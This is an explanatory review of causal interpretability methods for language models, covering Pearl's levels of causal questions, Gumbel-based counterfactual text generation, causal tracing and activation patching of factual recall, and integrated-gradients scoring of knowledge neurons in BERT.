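Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests. An associational question is whether certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses, that is, whether p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), where h is the activation. Researchers can use probes to answer such questions. An interventional question is whether setting the activations to a chosen value h′ changes how often the model refuses. The probability of refusal is then written p(refusal | do(h = h′)), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. A counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt to which it had given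 a harmful answer.

Evidence from one level does not generally answer a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that ablation and patching provide interventional evidence, but that papers often describe it in terms that suggest counterfactual conclusions. If patching some components changes a model's average output over a set of prompts, those components can influence the behaviour. This does not show that they were necessary for any particular answer, or that no other components could have played the same role.

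In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This judgement depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable results. The count also includes associational evidence described in causal terms, so it does not show that most claims labelled "counterfactual" are really interventional.

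Mueller, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, used "counterfactual" much more broadly in 2024. Mueller defined a counterfactual activation as any value that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including zero and the mean. Other researchers reserve the term for inputs that flip the answer. Mueller argued against this restriction because setting a responsible neuron to any unnatural value can reveal an effect that would otherwise stay hidden.

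The two usages are compatible because Mueller's describes an activation and Pearl's describes a question. A researcher who sets a neuron to zero on a thousand prompts and reports the average change has used counterfactual activations to answer an interventional question. The average may hide large effects on individual prompts. If the ablation raises the probability of "is" by 20 percentage points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the probability changed on every prompt.

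For a single prompt, the gap between the two levels is narrower in a language model than in medicine. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so one of the two outcomes remains unknown. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run a model on the same input under any intervention they like. The prompt and the weights fully determine the next-word probabilities, so a patched run on "The manager" answers a counterfactual question by showing exactly what the probability of "is" would have been on that prompt with that activation. Joshi and colleagues' warning about necessity still applies to averages, and their warning about uniqueness applies even to a single prompt, since other components might have had the same effect. Redundant components complicate claims about both necessity and uniqueness.

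### What a sampled sentence would have been

A language model usually generates text by drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities. If a researcher has a model write a sentence about the Louvre, then edits the model and generates another, the two sentences may differ because of the edit or because of the random draws. To find out what the original sentence would have been under the edit, the researcher has to use the same randomness both times.

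Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, the trick draws a random number from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the token's logit. The token with the highest total becomes the next token:

next token = the token w with the largest value of logit(w) + noise(w)

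This selects each token with exactly the probability that softmax would give it. All the randomness now comes from the noise, so the same logits and noise always produce the same text.

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps, abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the unobserved noise from what happened. Many noise values could have produced a given sentence, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample from those consistent with it. At each position, they draw the observed token's total, its logit plus noise, from a Gumbel distribution centred on the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits. They then draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution centred on that token's logit, restricted to values below the observed token's total. Subtracting the original logits leaves the noise. Action means intervening on the weights, activations or prompt.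 For prediction, they run the altered model from the start and add the inferred noise to its new logits. If the new text runs longer than the original, they draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

Suppose a model chooses "Paris", with a logit of 2, over "Rome", with a logit of 0.5. Noise values of 0.3 for "Paris" and 1.1 for "Rome" are consistent with this choice, since they give totals of 2.3 and 1.6. If an edit changes the logits to 1 for "Paris" and 1.5 for "Rome", the same noise gives totals of 1.3 and 2.6, and the answer changes to "Rome". But noise values of 1.6 and 0.2 are also consistent with the original choice, since they give totals of 3.6 and 0.7. With that noise, the totals after the edit are 2.6 and 1.7, and the answer is still "Paris".

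Averaged over all the noise that fits each original answer, 46% of the "Paris" answers would stay the same, although the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of only 38%. Every "Rome" answer would stay the same. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that an outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the original. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to work out how a text would have continued after a change to the prompt. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies it to student writing, replaying the noise behind an essay with a new target score in the prompt to get a similar essay of different quality.

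The method assumes a particular way of drawing tokens, and no amount of output can confirm that assumption because other ways give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. For instance, a program could divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities and pick a random point. If it reused that point after an edit, the result could depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only option when there are more than two tokens and each token's total is its logit plus independent noise from one common distribution. They acknowledge that other stable mechanisms exist outside those conditions.

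They used the method to look for side effects of several common interventions. Using MEMIT, a method from Meng and colleagues that rewrites MLP weights, the researchers edited one copy of GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and another to place the natural habitat of koalas in New Zealand. They also steered internal representations towards truthfulness or a different gender, and compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version. For each comparison, the original model continued 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words, and the researchers generated the counterfactual of each continuation. Few of these sentences would be related to the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should have changed almost none of them.

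None of the interventions was that precise. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10% to 15% of the text between original and counterfactual. In one comparison, instruction tuning changed a text about an Egyptian weightlifter into one about a squash player. Edit distance can exaggerate this imprecision, because one changed token alters the context for every token after it. A small shift in the logits near the start of a sentence may produce a very different ending.

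Ravfogel and colleagues also examined 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% kept it in Paris. The 45.4% is not the edit's failure rate, because the researchers had selected sentences that mentioned Paris, and counterfactual stability favours the original token, as in the example above. Many of the counterfactuals that placed the museum in Rome changed in other ways too. In one, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to either side effects of the edit or the model's existing associations between a city and the rest of the sentence. The new founder could reflect such an association, since a pope is arguably a more likely founder for a museum in Rome, but their test cannot separate the two explanations.

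## How causal tracing works

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues damaged the subject of a prompt so that the model tended to get the answer wrong, then restored clean activations at one location after another to see which brought the correct answer back. Vig and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction, inserting an altered activation while the model processed an ordinary prompt and measuring how much the output changed. Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

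### The three runs

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records the probability of "Seattle" and the state of the residual stream at every token and layer.

The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so it still indicates that the answer is a place, but the model has little information about the landmark. The noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. Meng and colleagues sampled the noise ten times for each prompt so that no result would depend on a single draw.

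The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and one layer, the researcher replaces the state with its stored value from the clean run, and the model computes everything after that as usual. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a grid of results. If P is the probability of the correct answer, the two effects are

total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

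indirect effect = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after the researcher restores one state. The total effect is then 70 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 35.

The indirect effects of different locations do not add up to the total effect. For example, the states at layers 14 and 15 of the same token contain much the same information, so restoring either one might recover half of the lost probability, but restoring both might not recover all of it. A high indirect effect shows that restoring a clean state is enough to recover some of the lost probability, but it does not show that the state is necessary for the answer.

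### Results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoration worked best in two regions of the grid. One was at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. This was no surprise, because the model computes its prediction from the final state at that token, and restoring that state recovers the whole clean probability. The other region was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is the end of "Needle" in the example. In a left-to-right model, this is the first position from which attention can see the subject's full name. Restoring a single state there raised the probability of the answer by up to 8.7 points on average, with the peak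 at layer 15. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what seems to be the same peak, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

A hidden state contains everything that the attention and MLP layers have written to the residual stream so far, so this result does not show which kind of layer matters. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring the outputs of each kind separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information accumulates over several layers, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the largest gain from layers 13 to 22. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by at most 1.6 points. Attention had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window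 centred on layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

Individual prompts vary widely around these averages. When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the clean value, compared with 15.0% for the best single location used for all prompts. In some prompts, the decisive token was not the last token of the subject. It was "Windows" in a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Madame" in one about where Madame de Montesson died, so in that case the model may have been guessing from a French title.

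### Freezing the MLP layers

A clean state in a low layer might help because it already contains the city, or because it identifies only the landmark and later layers supply the city. In a second experiment that bears on this question, Meng and colleagues recorded the outputs of the MLP layers at the last subject token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that token as before, but held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values so that these layers could not respond to the restored state.

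With the MLP layers frozen, restoring the lowest layers no longer had any effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention layers did not produce this difference. Clean states in low layers therefore seem to depend on the MLP layers above them for their effect. By the upper part of the middle range, the residual stream already contains most of the information used at the last token. Ordinary tracing could not have shown this, because it lets the restored state affect every later layer.

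However, the model computed the frozen outputs from a noisy subject, so they add misleading information to the residual stream. A state restored at layer 2 has 45 frozen MLP layers above it, while one restored at layer 30 has 17, so this interference could explain part of the loss at low layers. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because frozen attention outputs are also misleading and did much less harm.

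### From activations to a hypothesis about storage

Meng and colleagues used these results to propose an account of factual recall in which middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add the subject's properties to the residual stream. These additions accumulate, and attention in the upper layers copies them to the last token of the prompt. The researchers also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, partly because earlier work had found that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour.

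The measurements support only part of this account. Restoring certain activations makes the correct answer more likely, and the freezing experiment indicates that MLP layers help to produce those activations. Neither experiment shows that the weights of those layers contain the fact. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues tested a rival account in small models: subject embeddings store a landmark's city, and the MLP layer only selects it. Restoring clean MLP outputs would raise the probability of "Seattle" under that account too. Meng and colleagues tested storage separately, by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer.

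### Noise or a swapped subject

The size of the peak depends on how the researcher corrupts the subject. Meng and colleagues obtained much the same pattern when they matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, or when they also corrupted the token after the subject. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, instead of three times as large, lowered the probability too little for tracing to work well. But all these variants use noisy embeddings, which do not occur in training.

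Instead of adding noise, researchers can swap the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. Restoring five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely visible one with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

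The difference may arise partly because a swap tests only the chosen contrast, here between Paris and Rome. Noise removes more information, which leaves more for the clean activations to restore.

Noise may also disrupt the model's normal processing. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to most. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". When they restored an earlier group of heads that normally steers attention away from the repeated name, the model recovered its full preference for the right name in the swapped run but only 49% of it in the noisy run.

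Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task. Noise does not always give the stronger peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever suitable pairs exist, because the model then processes only ordinary text.

Experiments with swapped subjects suggest that newer models also process the subject in early layers. Hochman and colleagues copied the subject's representation from one layer into all later ones, which stops further processing at the subject's tokens, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. When they replaced the representation after that point with one from a different subject, the model failed more than 99%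 of the time. These tests covered whole layers, so they are evidence for where recall happens, but not for a special role of MLP layers.

### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured recovery in the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, the lead of the correct answer over a chosen alternative such as "Rome". For each measure, they added up the effects of the MLP layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the corresponding one for the middle subject tokens:

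| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Measuring effects by probability made the last subject token look more important under both kinds of corruption. With noise corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one.

The softmax function can produce such a gap. If the correct answer's logit is 4 below that of the only alternative in the corrupted run, a restoration that adds 2 to it raises the answer's probability from 1.8% to 11.9%, while one that adds 4 raises it to 50%. The second restoration's effect is twice as large in logits but almost five times as large in probability.

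Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If that answer has a probability of 3% in the corrupted run, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda missed one such attention head in the name task when they used probability, but detected it with the logit difference. A drawback of the logit difference is that the result depends on which alternative answer the researcher picks.

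### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring a window of several MLP layers together makes peaks look sharper. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring these layers together with the sum of their separate effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability, as Meng and colleagues did, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak near layer 15.

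There are at least two possible reasons why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than restoring single layers. Several layers may perform a computation together that none of them can perform alone. Restoring a window also stops all the layers in it from adding corrupted information to the stream, whereas the neighbours of a single restored layer still add it. In either case, a peak at layer 17 in a trace that uses ten-layer windows measures the effect of the whole window, not layer 17 alone. Zhang and Nanda advise researchers to try single layers first and use windows only if the individual effects are small.

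Even a complete state at one layer may not contain everything the model uses. Hochman and colleagues took the representation from the layer where the model had finished processing the subject and supplied it to all later layers, while the earlier layers received data from a different subject. Llama then gave the wrong answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56%. Later tokens evidently also draw on earlier versions of the subject's representation, and restoring one state at a time cannot reveal such combinations.

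### Corrupting the relation instead of the subject

Causal tracing tracks the information that the researcher removes. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) left the subject intact and added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of". They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoration at the last relation token raised the probability of the answer by 2.23 points, averaged over layers, while restoration at any other position raised it by no more than 0.06. The pattern was similar in GPT-J. In Llama 2 7B, the last relation token also had the largest effect, but it was only 0.06 points.

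Liu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation at its last token, from the early layers to the upper middle ones. However, that token is also the last token of the prompt, where restoration in the upper layers is bound to work well. Stronger evidence is that the MLP layers at this token had an effect from early in the network. These layers may contribute knowledge about the relation, such as which words are names of countries. Tracing that corrupts only the subject is poorly suited to finding this contribution, because the corrupted run still contains the relation.

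The same dependence appeared in the name task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three heads that copy the correct name. Corrupting the first mentions of both names instead let most versions of the method find all three.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A model can answer correctly without recalling a stored fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born, or because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for GPT-2 XL. They judged that the model probably relied on a heuristic for 510 of them. Using another test, based on the subject's popularity, they judged memorisation unlikely for 365.

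They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. To count as exact recall, a confident prediction also had to be correct, concern a subject with many Wikipedia page views and show no sign of a heuristic. For heuristic answers, they used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorised anything, and kept confident predictions that matched a known bias. Guesses were answers of the right type that the model did not give consistently across rewordings. A fourth set contained ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact.

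Tracing showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token only for exact recall. For guesses and ordinary sentences, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristic answers, no position was decisive. When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 cases of exact recall with 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses, the average still showed the middle-layer peak, although two-thirds of the cases came from sets without it. An average trace can therefore suggest a mechanism that most of the prompts do not share.

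These results strengthen the evidence linking the MLP peak to memorised facts, but the sets differ in other ways. Exact-recall predictions tended to have higher probabilities, and the traces within a set varied with the prediction's probability. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contained only 191 distinct facts, which the researchers expanded to 1,322 prompts by rewording. Their filters also missed some heuristics, especially for subjects that were not people.

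### Newer models

The peak at the last subject token also appears in models that do not read from left to right. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so every position can see the full subject. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two of them, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, alongside Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They kept the original noise level and ten-layer windows but measured the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered:

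share recovered = (P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)) / (P(clean run) − P(corrupted run))

In all four models, the main early peak was at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, and came mostly from the MLP layers. Dream's result is weak evidence that this pattern generalises, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5. LLaDA's result is stronger evidence, because its developers trained it from scratch.

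The peak was lower in the diffusion models. Among the third of facts that each model predicted most confidently, restoration recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama, 77% in Qwen, 53% in Dream and 31% in LLaDA. When Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities, restoration still recovered less in Dream than in Qwen, and less in LLaDA than in Llama. They conclude that recall is more spread out in diffusion models. Another possibility is that noise spreads more easily when every token can attend to every other, so one clean state has more corrupted information to counteract.

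Within each model, confidence also affected the height of the peak, but not its location. In Llama, restoration recovered 73% for the third of facts with the lowest confidence and 86% for the third with the highest. Differences in confidence could therefore explain some of the contrast that Saynova and colleagues found between recall and guesswork.

MLP layers may not dominate in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) traced 100 facts in 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In models based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the last subject token had an unusually large effect, and the paper concludes that these models store many of their facts there. But a version of the freezing experiment suggested that MLP layers matter more. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, severing the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated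 reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layers reduced it by 84%.

Choe and colleagues suggest that information can flow around a severed attention layer, so they also set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention sharply reduced how many of the model's top 50 predictions were words related to the subject. This measure covers everything associated with the subject, not just the answer to a particular question. Early attention may also matter without storing any facts, because it gathers the parts of a name at the last subject token and the MLP layers need the whole name to recognise the subject. Meng and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the strong effect of early attention they saw in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Park and Jo found that early attention also contributed in Qwen2.5 7B, but only secondarily.

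Many newer models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Restoring the output of such a layer does not show which expert produced the effect. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied this problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They added noise to the subject and measured logit differences, but they restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they did not test for the peak at the subject.

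For each model, Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on 128 others. In Qwen3, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's average effect and recovered more than the other active experts. Restoring it still never made the correct answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, the chosen expert in layer 19 recovered less on average than the other active expert, but the pair active in the clean run recovered more than randomly chosen pairs. Tracing could therefore attribute the effect in Mixtral only to a combination of experts.

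## How knowledge attribution scores neurons

Knowledge attribution scores each neuron separately, whereas researchers using causal tracing restore a state or layer output that combines the contributions of thousands of neurons. Dai and colleagues gave BERT cloze prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin", and kept the few neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the prompt. They computed the scores by adapting integrated gradients, a method for dividing a prediction among the input features.

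### Integrated gradients

A simple way to measure a feature's contribution is to multiply its value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output, but in a neural network it can be zero even when the output depends on the feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no contribution, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

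Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example, the path goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

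The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is known as completeness:

score₁ + score₂ + … = F(x) − F(x′)

The reason is that each small step along the path changes every feature slightly, and the output changes by the sum of these feature changes, each multiplied by the gradient for that feature. Adding up the output changes from all the steps gives the total change in output.

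Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how interacting features share it. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, which go from 0 and 0 in the baseline to 1 and 3 in the input. Along the straight path the first number is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, switches the features to their actual values one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. In favour of the straight path, they prove that no other single path always gives equal credit to features that have equal values and interchangeable roles. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count the path and the baseline among the choices that define what an attribution means, and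 argue that researchers should report both.

In practice, a program adds up the gradients at a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output and adding steps if the two do not match.

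### From input features to neurons

There is more than one way to extend this method to the inside of a network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) keeps the path in the input and measures how much of its effect passes through a given neuron, a quantity known as conductance. Dai and colleagues leave the prompt alone and vary the neuron's own activation instead, from zero to its actual value. If P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is v, and w̄ is its actual activation on the prompt, the score is

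Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the gradient of the probability with respect to the activation. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps:

Attr ≈ (w̄ / 20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

Knowledge attribution scores neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so it cannot find neurons that recognise the subject at the subject's tokens. Those tokens are where Meng and colleagues found the middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL.

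Later papers apply the same formula to other outputs. Arora and colleagues use the difference between two logits. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses the log probability of the answer, summed over its tokens, so the answer can be longer than one token.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical scores. Integrated gradients guarantees this for input features, where the requirement makes sense because both networks share them, but the guarantee does not extend to neurons. The two networks may have entirely different neurons, so a neuron's score describes one particular network rather than the behaviour it shares with others.

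### An example of saturation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on a prompt, and the probability of the correct answer depends on the activation w as

P(w) = sigmoid(4w − 3), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Raising the neuron's activation w from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the correct answer from 4.7% to 99.3%, so the neuron largely determines whether the model answers correctly. Yet the gradient at w = 2 is only 0.027, because the probability is already close to 100% and has little room to rise. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score of 0.053.

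The gradient is much larger earlier on the path. It reaches 1 at w = 0.75, where the probability is 50%, and about 96% of the increase in probability has happened by w = 1.5. The integral includes this steep part and comes to 0.946. The 20-step approximation gives 0.938.

How much the integral matters depends on the choice of output:

| Output | Gradient × activation | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.053 | 0.946 |
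| Log probability | 0.054 | 3.04 |
| Logit, 4w − 3 | 8 | 8 |

In this example the logit is linear in the activation, so one gradient is enough to measure the activation's effect on the logit. The saturation comes entirely from converting the logit to a probability. In a real model, later layers are also nonlinear, so the gradient of a logit can be misleading too.

### One neuron or a whole layer

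The formula of Dai and colleagues has a much simpler form. Only one quantity varies in it, so the integral undoes the derivative. Writing v for αw̄ gives

Attr = ∫ P′(v) dv from 0 to w̄ = P(w̄) − P(0)

Completeness for a single feature makes a neuron's score equal to the effect of a zero ablation, which is the amount the probability falls when a researcher sets the neuron to zero. Two runs of the model, one ordinary and one with the neuron at zero, would give the exact score that the 20 gradients approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the single-feature case when they explain why integrated gradients gives credit to any feature that changes the output by itself.

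The same derivation works for any baseline b and gives P(w̄) − P(b). If b is the neuron's activation on "The capital of France is ___", the score is the effect of patching that activation into the prompt about Ireland.

Gradients save time only if one computation serves many neurons. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients, gives the gradient for every neuron in a layer at once. To exploit this, a program has to scale all the layer's activations together. If h̄ is the list of actual activations in the layer, the score of neuron i becomes

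layer scoreᵢ = h̄ᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh̄)/∂hᵢ dα

These scores add up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero at that position, a property called completeness. The effects of ablating each neuron separately need not add up to this total. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes completeness for the hidden layers of an image network.

The two versions can rank neurons very differently. For example, a layer could have two neurons, each with an activation of 2. In one model, either neuron is enough for the correct answer, with P = sigmoid(4w₁ + 4w₂ − 3). In another, both are necessary, with P = sigmoid(4w₁ + 4w₂ − 13).

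| Fall in probability, or score | Either neuron is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Setting one neuron to zero | 0.007 | 0.946 |
| Layer score of each neuron | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Setting both neurons to zero | 0.953 | 0.953 |

Ablating one neuron at a time makes each neuron look irrelevant in the first model, where the neurons are redundant, and almost solely responsible in the second, where they work only in combination. Scaling the layer finds the redundant neurons, but it gives the same scores in both models, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

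Dai and colleagues give the formula for a single neuron, but the speed of their program suggests that it scaled all the neurons in a layer together. They report that finding the knowledge neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Varying each of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons separately, in 20 steps on nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, or half a million per second, which is implausible for the V100 graphics processors they used. Scaling the 12 layers one at a time would take only 2,160 gradient computations.

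### Selecting the knowledge neurons

A neuron can score highly on a prompt for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the sentence's grammar or a particular word in it. Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact would share the neurons that express the fact but not these other neurons. They took their wordings from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates, and kept the 34 relations with at least four templates. This gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, or about nine per fact.

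For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. If the top neuron scored 0.10, for example, the threshold was 0.02. They then kept only the neurons that passed in more than 70% of a fact's prompts, or at least seven out of nine. For each relation, they raised or lowered the 70% threshold five percentage points at a time, if needed, until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

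The procedure found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. Dai and colleagues tuned the selection to produce between two and five, so this average is not evidence that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact. The threshold for each prompt is also relative to the largest contribution, so some neurons could pass even if a thousand neurons each made a tiny contribution.

Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues selected neurons by their activation instead. This method chose 3.96 neurons per fact, and facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them. Knowledge attribution evidently finds more specific neurons, though some of them may represent a relation such as "capital of" rather than any one fact.

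Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers. Dai and colleagues note that this agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that upper layers respond to more abstract patterns. However, Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the upper layers are the last to influence the prediction.

### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

To test the selected neurons, Dai and colleagues set all of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, or doubled their activations, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

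| Neurons chosen by | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge attribution | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation alone | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, averaged over facts. A 29.03% drop would reduce a probability of 50% to about 35%, which might not change the model's top answer.

Whether the suppression result is independent evidence depends on which version of the score the researchers computed. With the printed formula, a high score already means that setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability. Suppressing the chosen neurons on the same prompts would repeat the measurement that selected them, adding only information about how the neurons act in combination. If the program scaled whole layers, suppression is a stronger test, because suppressing a neuron with a high layer score may have almost no effect while the others remain active, as in the example with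 two redundant neurons.

Doubling the activation is more informative under either version because it goes beyond the range the score covers. In the saturation example, the neuron has a score of 0.946, but doubling its activation could raise the probability by only 0.7 percentage points. The way Dai and colleagues chose the neurons therefore did not guarantee an average increase of 31.17%. That increase suggests the probability was far from saturated on many of the prompts.

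The comparison with the activation baseline mainly shows that a neuron can be very active without contributing to the answer. A harder comparison would have used neurons that matter for a different fact with the same relation, such as the capital of France.

An independent replication in the open-source repository *knowledge neurons*, run on the lower-case version of BERT-base, found suppression and amplification effects close to the original ones. Suppressing a fact's neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original experiments, and the replication's author suspected that some of the supposedly unrelated prompts expressed the same fact. The repository's example code sets the score threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.2 and requires a neuron to pass in 50% of prompts instead of 70%, so users who follow it may get a different set of neurons.

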